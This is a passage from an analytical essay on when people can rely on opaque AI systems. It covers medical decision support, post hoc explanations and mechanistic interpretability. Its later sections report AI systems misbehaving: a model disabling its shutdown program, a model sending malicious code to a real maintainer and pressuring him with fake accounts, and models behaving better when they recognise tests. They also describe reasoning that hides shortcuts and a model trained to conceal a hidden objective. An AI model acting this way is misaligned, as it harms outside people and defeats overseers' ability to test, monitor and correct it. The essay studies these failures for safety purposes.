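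Evidence from real consultations is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The investigators looked for signs that physicians were simply adopting its assessments. A classifier did hardly better than chance at identifying from physicians' notes which consultations had used PreA. The investigators also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

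The trial's investigators call this compelling evidence against direct adoption, which seems too strong. If PreA usually agreed with what the physicians would have concluded on their own, the notes would look similar whether or not the physicians copied it. Copying would matter most in the few cases where PreA was wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss it there.

Investigators can learn more by recording a physician's decision before and after she sees the AI's advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this design with 50 American physicians, who watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and could then revise it with an AI's help. With enough cases, the two sets of decisions show how often advice turns a wrong decision into a right one and how often it does the reverse. Such studies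 have to include some wrong advice to measure whether physicians resist it.

Language models might make automation bias worse, because they write fluently and sound confident. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### The argument over post hoc explanations

Many people hope that explanations will make review more effective. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation after the output, by approximating the model. Typically, a simpler model learns to imitate the opaque one, and the user sees how the simpler model would have reached the answer. For the breast program, the explanation might attribute a high score mostly to one region of the image. An interpretable model, such as the corrected pneumonia model, is different because people can read the actual rules that produce its predictions.

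Babic and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't require post hoc explanations for medical AI. These explanations come from a simpler model built to approximate the opaque one. The main objection is that they may not describe how the opaque model reached its answer. If the models agree in 95% of cases, then in one case in 20 the explanation is for an answer that the opaque model didn't give. Even when the answers match, the models may have reached them differently. Users then feel that they understand the system when they don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

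They also object that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation, even if experts can see no good reason for it, and that an inaccurate account of a decision could mislead an investigation after an accident. They add that requiring explanations might keep the most accurate models off the market if simpler models can't imitate them well.

Instead, they want regulators to examine how well a system performs when its intended users work with it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. Like London, they compare medical AI with drugs, which doctors prescribe without knowing the details of the trials. They also suggest letting users change the inputs to see how the output changes. A clinician could use this to check whether a program that uses family history takes a patient's sister into account.

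Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses an AI system to decide who gets one, they think it should use an interpretable model, even if it is less accurate. Patients can then know in advance how the hospital will choose between them. This reason is separate from reliability, so it would still apply if an opaque model had a perfect testing record.

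*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that these explanations only approximate a model but argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding of a system, make clinicians who work with AI more accurate, and help them justify the decisions they make with it.

The first claim seems right. Functional understanding is roughly knowing how a system behaves, rather than which internal computations produce that behaviour. An approximation can provide some of this understanding to someone who knows what it leaves out. If explanations repeatedly highlight a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, staff have a good reason to test whether the program still works without the label. Babic and colleagues also allow for this kind of use, since they think approximations can help researchers form hypotheses to test.

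The evidence that explanations make clinicians more accurate is weaker. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last improvement wasn't statistically significant.

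Some studies report a benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it gave participants only correct advice. When the advice is right, an explanation that makes people more willing to agree will improve their accuracy even if it doesn't help them judge the advice. To distinguish persuasion from understanding, investigators also need to test how people respond when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

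Whether a clinician is justified depends on what she says. If she tells a patient that the program gave a high score *because of* a shadow in the left breast, she may be wrong about the program. She would be better justified in saying that about 9 in 100 women with similar scores developed cancer within five years. An explanation of the score can add to her justification if it leads her to something she can examine herself.

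### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions when they help people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out on its north side. A list of the features that most influenced the AI would do little to help people verify this, but if the AI draws the route, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. The route is a witness, like the multipliers that prove a greatest common divisor.

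This could account for much of the disagreement over post hoc explanations. Babic and colleagues are right that an approximate account of a model is a poor guide to its internal workings, but a clinician often needs help understanding the patient instead. When the program in MASAI marked a suspicious area on a mammogram, the radiologist could look at that area and judge it for herself. The mark would have been useful even if the network had relied on something else.

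A program that warns against combining two drugs can link to the official labelling, and a chatbot can cite the guideline passage that supports its advice. The user has to open the source and consider what it leaves out, since an unread citation may only make the answer more persuasive. For example, a guideline can confirm that a drug suits most patients with a condition without showing that it suits a particular patient.

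Checks like these also make the reviewer's decisions more accurate. In the earlier example, she corrected 40% of the AI's errors and overturned 2% of its correct answers. If a marked image or a cited passage let her correct 70% of the errors and overturn only 0.5% of the correct answers, the final error rate would fall from 4.9% to about 2%.

An explanation can't do this for the breast program's score if the relevant tissue changes are invisible. A highlighted region would show the radiologist where to look, but she couldn't recognise anything there as a sign of future cancer, so she would still have to rely on the maker's studies.

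## What do scientists seek when they study a model's internals?

A radiologist can learn from the maker's studies how often women with a given score develop breast cancer, but not how the network arrives at the score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the computations inside a network to learn how it produces its outputs.

Scientists usually study a model's internals in three steps. First, they look for patterns in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and try to find out what each pattern stands for. Next, they trace how later layers combine these patterns into an output. Then they change a pattern while the network is running and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

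Researchers could easily mistake a coincidence for a cause if they didn't test what happens when they erase a pattern from the network. Suppose a pattern in the breast program's network appears only for mammograms from one hospital, where the scores are unusually high. The network might be raising the scores because of the hospital or because of something in the tissue of that hospital's patients. If researchers erase the pattern and the scores stay the same, the pattern probably isn't causing them.

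### A network that adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, does modular addition. This is like adding on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again at 12. The transformer's task used 113 instead of 12, so 60 + 70 is 17. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

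Nobody told the network that these numbers go round in a circle, but it learned to represent them that way. Imagine a dial whose hand makes k full turns as a number goes from 0 to 113. Each number a then corresponds to turning the hand through an angle of

w × a, where w = 2πk/113

The network represents a by the sine and cosine of this angle. To add b, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

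With a similar rule for the sine, this gives the position of the hand after both turns. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 if c is the right answer, because the hand for c then points the same way as the hand for a + b. It is lower for every other answer.

A single dial would score some wrong answers almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70, the k = 14 dial scores the right answer, 17, at 1 and a wrong answer, 25, at 0.998. The k = 35 dial scores 25 at −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals only about 1.4.

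If this explanation is right, removing any of the five frequencies from the network's calculation should make the network much worse, and removing other frequencies should do little harm. Nanda and colleagues found both effects. When they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, its loss, the measure of error used in training, fell by 70%. When they instead blocked the five frequencies in its last step, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

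The explanation also showed why the network improved suddenly during training. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the dials, although its results on new pairs hardly changed. The jump came when the training method, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that interpretability can explain how a network learns as well as how it works. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such a jump would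 happen.

Someone who only wanted to use this network would not need an explanation of how it works. A computer could check all 12,769 of its answers in a moment, and the explanation would then give no further reason to rely on them.

### Does the explanation apply to other networks?

Scientists usually want an explanation that covers more than one network. Early evidence was discouraging. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that other researchers found networks that average the two numbers' positions on a dial instead of adding the turns, and some that do both. One group extended the dial explanation to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a list, but another group found a different mechanism in networks trained the same way.

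McCracken and colleagues argue that all the known methods for modular addition follow one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, neurons with the same frequency narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on their dial, and the right answer is the number that fits all the dials.

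Their theory makes a testable prediction. In most of the networks they consider, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the clock's size, so each tenfold increase in size should add the same number of frequencies. They trained networks on clocks of very different sizes, and a logarithmic curve fitted the results closely.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen (2026) applied the dial explanation to multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply on a clock used every frequency, with no simple pattern. Nguyen suspected that they had listed the numbers in the wrong order. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 6 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 7. Exponents repeat every 6 on this clock, so 7 becomes 1, and the answer is 3¹, or 3. Ordinary multiplication gives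 the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

When Nguyen ordered the numbers on the 113-hour clock by their exponents, four frequencies stood out. In this order, 496 of the network's 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas none did in the usual order. He found a similar pattern on clocks of ten different sizes. The paper doesn't report any experiments in which he removed a frequency, so its evidence is weaker than the evidence about addition. But the match is close enough to make the explanation very plausible.

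### What can researchers explain in large models?

Modular addition was a good place to start because mathematicians already had the tools to describe it, whereas nobody has a formula for what a language model does when it answers a question about history. A language model's individual neurons are also hard to interpret. Networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

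One way to separate these concepts is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers call these items features and work out what each one stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers studying why models make things up used this method to find features that seemed to show whether a model knew any facts about a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make a model invent facts instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to simple questions.

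Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, explained a more complicated behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the rate expected from guessing. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusing requests, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised its accuracy to 93%.

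This is good evidence that the feature was a large part of the cause. The explanation is incomplete, because the model still got about nine questions wrong that it had originally answered correctly. The researchers also present the result as preliminary, and it concerns one habit of one model.

Other methods describe activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the words must contain information about the activation. But they may not mean what a human reader thinks they mean, since the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent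 methods. Babic and colleagues made a similar complaint about post hoc explanations.

Researchers can also look for the intermediate concepts a model uses to reach an answer. If asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, for instance, the model may represent "Peru" before it produces "sol". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out such concepts, mostly by discarding the data that gave poor results.

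Even a perfect list of features wouldn't let researchers read a model like a computer program. Features share limited space inside the network, so the weights can connect features that never occur together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, a strong connection between a feature for penguins and one for tax law could look like part of the model's reasoning but have no useful function.

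Some researchers think that networks are easier to read than this suggests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that people can describe single neurons concisely and predict when those neurons will be active. The researchers work for Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, so even a good short label can be incomplete. If the findings are right, researchers may need sparse autoencoders less, but they would still have to explain how a huge number of neurons together produce an answer.

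### Why two research teams changed their aims

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on modular addition, leads the team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* he and his colleagues say they were disappointed with their own and others' progress towards complete explanations. Sparse autoencoders, for example, still reproduce a model's activations only approximately, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear. Also, when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which can make an important part look useless.

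The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the autoencoders' error, without knowing how small it had to be for the features to be useful. Its members now prefer tasks with measurable results. For instance, they had predicted that detectors built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was generally false. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't expected. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better.

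Researchers sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, and after that Gemini always complied. Their explanation had correctly predicted this result, so they had learned something real about the model. But they hadn't gained mechanistic understanding, because they still didn't know which internal computations had led Gemini to disable the program.

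Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has focused more on work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, and it has also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction. One reason Lindsey gives is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from what they write.

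Neither team has shown that a complete explanation of a large model is impossible. DeepMind's researchers want more researchers to take the practical approach, but they don't claim that work towards a complete explanation is useless or should stop. They describe it as one bet among several. But hospitals and banks shouldn't plan on having such an explanation soon.

### Does a good explanation have to be of a good model?

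A user needs an AI system to be right often enough for her purpose, while a scientist wants a true account of the system that applies to more than one case and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes part of it. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. After 5,000 passes through its training data, the adding network was useless for adding new pairs of numbers but very informative for researchers studying how networks learn. A bank could safely use an accurate program even if everyone misunderstood how it worked.

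The two standards also differ in how they treat a partial explanation. The dial formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the adding network's scores, which is impressive in a field where researchers often explain much less. But if a hospital relied on such an explanation instead of testing a program, the unexplained 5% might include the cases in which the program fails. A scientist can leave those cases for a later paper, while the hospital has to know how often they occur. It may be able to learn this from a good test even if nobody can explain any of the failures.

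### Understanding the world through a model

Many scientists who use AI are not interested in the model itself. A biologist may want to know why some tissue becomes cancerous, and she will care about a network's internals only if they help her find out.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this kind of understanding is often limited less by a model's opacity than by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, which she calls "link uncertainty". Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to melanoma, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to what they understand about the disease. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. However accurate the network was, there was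 little evidence about why faces and orientation should be related, and it might have been responding to how people groomed themselves or posed.

The pneumonia model supports her argument. Researchers could understand its rule about asthma and still wrongly conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. To interpret the rule correctly, they also needed to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

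Opacity can still make it harder to collect the evidence that Sullivan asks for. Suppose researchers discovered that the breast program gives higher scores to women with a particular branching pattern in their tissue. They wouldn't know whether the pattern was an early stage of cancer, a cause of it or a harmless effect of something else that raises the risk. But pathologists, who now have only a score, would at least know what to look for under the microscope.

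Another philosopher, Eamon Duede, argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that opacity does little harm if a model only suggests ideas that scientists then test independently. He relies on an old distinction between how someone comes up with an idea and how they justify it. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others and examined which of these mattered most to its predictions. This led them to a conjecture, which they corrected and then proved. The proof justifies the theorem, so it doesn't matter that nobody fully understood the network. Similarly, a laboratory can test whether one of OpenAI's proteins binds its target without knowing how GPT-6.2 designed it.

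Duede's argument is convincing where scientists can test every suggestion, but weaker where testing is expensive. A program might rank 10,000 possible drugs for a laboratory that can afford to test only 20. The tests will reveal any bad drugs among the 20, but not a good one that the program ranked 5,000th. If the laboratory's managers rely on the ranking as well as the tests, they need some evidence about what it tends to miss. They could get this by testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked drugs, again without looking inside the program.

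### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration about AI companies' efforts to solve famous problems, on 11 September 2026. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which they consider the real aim of mathematics.

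Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for finding new ideas, and even a sure sign of it, because people had no other way to solve one. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can now produce a correct solution before anyone has understood the ideas in it, as happened two months later with the Riemann hypothesis. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true statements could harm how mathematicians turn solutions into shared knowledge. They also point out that people learn to ask new questions by spending years on old ones, so students may lose some of this training if AI does the work for them.

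By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures, but some mathematicians criticized it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks mathematicians have always been selective about what they understand and often use theorems they haven't fully understood. In his view, formally verified AI proofs simply give them more theorems to build on. He compares the loss of difficult problems to the way GPS made an old and highly prized navigation skill unnecessary.

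The other reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He completely agrees that understanding matters more than results, but he points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publications. He writes that it would be odd to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it well.

Doğan's criticism seems fair, but it is a reason for universities to change what they reward, not an objection to the medallists' main point. Nguyen is right about a mathematician who needs a theorem only as a premise, but the comparison with GPS works less well for someone who wants to discover the next theorem. A sailor using GPS wants only her position, while a mathematician usually hopes to learn from a proof what else its method can do.

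### What does understanding add?

Understanding why a method works may help someone use it on a new problem. Huu Danh Nguyen could make sense of the multiplying networks because earlier researchers had explained how similar networks add. A list of 12,769 correct sums wouldn't have helped him, because it shows only that one network can do one task, and the list would be the same if the network had memorised every answer.

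Understanding can also help people repair or redesign a system. The pneumonia researchers could correct their readable model by changing one weight, and Goel and colleagues restored most of Haiku's accuracy by suppressing one feature. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an attempt to use the dial explanation to design a network. The researchers expected that a network restricted so that it couldn't easily memorise sums would learn the general method without a long period of memorisation. Developers don't always need to understand a fault to fix it, since retraining on better data may be enough. Either way, they have to retest the system, because correcting one fault may cause another.

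Finally, a good explanation raises questions that nobody would have thought to ask before. Once researchers knew that some networks add using dials, they could ask whether all networks do, and why some end up with five frequencies instead of fifty. Similarly, if researchers found which changes in breast tissue lead the program to give a high score, doctors could ask whether treating those changes would prevent some of the cancers.

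## When does reliance need evidence from inside the model?

A program's results on old mammograms are fair evidence of how it will score similar new ones, because it can't detect that it is being tested. Some language models can, and they may behave better during a test than in real use. Test results are also weaker evidence when nobody can judge the output, when a single failure would do great harm, or when people use a system in conditions unlike those of the tests. Evidence about the model's internals might help in these cases, but it is often easier to limit what people use the system for or find a better way to check it.

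### When a model recognises a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

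Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated tools so that nothing a model did could reach the internet. They summarised the run until the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued from the summary. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

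With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue with all 16 additions, it went on attacking in every run. In another 25 runs, they also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

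A model's answers about how it ought to behave are poor evidence of how it will behave. A hospital that asked a model a hundred questions about patient confidentiality would mainly learn how the model answers such questions, and little about whether it would keep patient information confidential.

The researchers also ran a broader test with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect the limits set for them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

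The number of test failures alone is not enough to tell whether a newer model behaves better or just recognises more of the tests. Suppose an older model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 100 out of 1,000, while a newer model misbehaves in only 10. If the newer model also recognised none of the tests, its failure rate really is a tenth of the older model's. But if it recognised 900 of them and behaved well in all of those, its 10 failures came from the remaining 100. That is a failure rate of 10%, the same as the older model's, and the two models might be equally bad in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

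Testers could try counting only the tests that the model didn't recognise. If a model passed 3,000 tests but recognised 2,900 of them, only 100 would count, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. But the testers would have to know which 100 those were, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea unprompted. The question may have prompted some of those answers as guesses, so neither figure is an exact measure of how often the model recognised a test.

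Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may misbehave when it thinks its surroundings are fake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers not to dismiss such failures. Models sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic.

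Internal evidence could help here. Researchers can look for a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour became more common in some tests. If a model's behaviour didn't change, testers would have more reason to accept its good results, but they couldn't be sure, because the model might also use other patterns to recognise tests.

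More realistic tests can help without access to the model's internals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that models couldn't reliably tell from real use, and reports no confirmed sabotage. But such tests may become harder to build as models improve. In its later work on sabotage, UK AISI asks readers to interpret its results cautiously, partly because models increasingly notice that they are being tested.

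The simplest protection against an incident like July's is to use the model more narrowly. Without internet access, Mythos 5 couldn't have contacted the maintainer, whatever its goals. But the barrier has to hold, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a separate July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain OpenAI's most capable models. Restricting access also makes a model less useful. A company that wants a model to answer email or manage servers has to give it access that would let it do damage, so how it behaves when nobody is testing it matters.

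### Can written reasoning show what a model is doing?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is much easier for people to read than activations, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that it was crucial to understanding the July incident. But it is an output of the model, not a record of its internal computations, so it can be as misleading as any other output.

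When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the software project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, even though many real programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In a preliminary look at the model's written reasoning, the researchers found the same sort of mistakes. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, although they admit that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

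Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning may read that the target is simulated and conclude that there is nothing to report. Anthropic found that its monitoring program would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents for this reason. Reasoning can also leave out the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

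Training can make the reasoning less informative too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run didn't produce any of Google's released models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, which show that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

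If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was becoming much more honest. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, suspicious words stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

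Like the weak checks on multiplication described earlier, the penalty failed because training favoured whatever passed. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who want to use reasoning as evidence should probably follow the same rule, and anyone relying on that evidence should ask whether they did.

Google's researchers discovered the silent shortcuts from the solutions, without having to understand the network. Where people can inspect the finished work, doing so is usually a better check than looking inside the model. For example, they can take a program that passes the tests its author could see and run it on new ones. Evidence from inside the model would be more valuable where a shortcut left no visible trace in the result.

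### When nobody can judge the answer

Suppose a company asks a model to assess whether the company's next, more powerful model is safe. The model writes a 400-page assessment concluding that the new model is safe. Staff can check individual statements, but they can't tell whether the assessment leaves out something important, and there may be no earlier assessments whose accuracy they could measure. If the model consistently favoured its successors, the bias might go unnoticed.

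Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find an aim like this. They trained a model to give the answers it expected automated graders to score highly, even when users wouldn't want them. The model had learned about the graders' supposed weaknesses from invented documents, which claimed, for instance, that the graders liked recipes containing chocolate. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

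This is some of the best evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show that the teams succeeded because they examined the network. The successful teams also had the training data, where a search could find the invented documents. Some auditors used sparse autoencoders to examine the network's features, but others made a lot of progress with the data. Three successes is also a small sample, and all three teams examined the same model. Even if their results were independent, a method that worked only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop looking.

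Even with a perfect audit of the model's aims, the company wouldn't know whether the 400 pages were correct, since an honest assessor can make mistakes. Internal evidence might help the staff find some of those mistakes. For instance, the features that seem to show whether a model has learned any facts about a person could help them spot invented details. But internal evidence about the assessor can't replace evidence about the new model, the subject of the assessment.

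The company could get more from a narrower request, such as asking the model to list specific faults in its successor with instructions for reproducing each one. If the model reports five faults, staff can reproduce all five without trusting it. They can't check its claim that there are no others, so they shouldn't treat that claim as a reason to release the new model.

### Could interpretability reliably detect deception?

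Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for internal evidence in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), shortly after the audit experiment. He argued that because developers train models instead of writing them line by line, a model can acquire tendencies that nobody intended. A tendency to deceive people is particularly hard to find from outside because a deceptive model would try to hide it. He wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as more ordinary flaws. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei feared that much more powerful AI might arrive first, and thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems work.

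Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to this kind of hope a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that a sufficiently capable model might fool any test of its behaviour, but he doubted that interpretability could reliably detect deception either. The available methods are approximate, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't rule out a form they didn't look for. A very capable model might also learn to hide from their methods. Nanda still wanted people to use interpretability alongside behavioural tests, as one safeguard among several.

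Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, and both could be right. Amodei hoped to detect *most* problems, and Nanda denied that researchers could be highly confident of having missed none. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models had a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit found 80 of these and never raised a false alarm. The audit would clear the other 920 models, of which 20 (about 2%) would be dangerous. That is much lower than the original 10%, but still too high if one of those models could do catastrophic harm.

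In practice, nobody knows the 80% figure. To measure it, researchers would need many deceptive models whose aims they already knew, and so far they have mostly had to create such models themselves. Aims that arise by accident during ordinary training might be harder to find than planted ones.

Finding a sign of trouble inside a model is much stronger evidence than finding none. If auditors find a pattern that seems to make a model hide faults in its work, they can suppress the pattern and see whether the model starts reporting the faults. They can't confirm the absence of a problem this way. Internal evidence can therefore justify not relying on a model better than it can justify relying on one. Developers could weaken even the evidence of trouble by training a model until the detector stopped flagging it, since this might teach the model to avoid the detector. Google's accidental penalty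 similarly taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

### When one failure would be too many

Amodei also hoped that interpretability would allow people to use AI where even a few mistakes would be very harmful. Testing alone can't establish the extremely low failure rates that some of these uses require. Neither can a partial explanation of the model, because a failure may come from the part that nobody has explained.

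Sometimes a simple device can provide better protection than either testing a model or examining its internals. Suppose an AI system sets the doses for a hospital's drug pumps, and testing has shown that at most 1 in 10,000 doses is dangerous. If the hospital gives 100,000 doses a year, up to ten could still be dangerous. The hospital could fit each pump with a limiter that blocks any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight. Engineers can prove that the limiter follows this rule, and it prevents these overdoses whether they come from the AI system, a typing mistake or a hacker. It doesn't prevent doses that are too low, so the hospital also needs to know how often those occur and how quickly a nurse would notice.

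The limiter works because someone can state in advance what a dangerous output looks like. Nobody can do this for a model that writes power grid software, since a harmful change may look useful until it causes a blackout. Engineers can instead test the change on a copy of the grid, or install it in one town first and keep the old software ready. These precautions turn one huge possible failure into several smaller ones that people can learn from.

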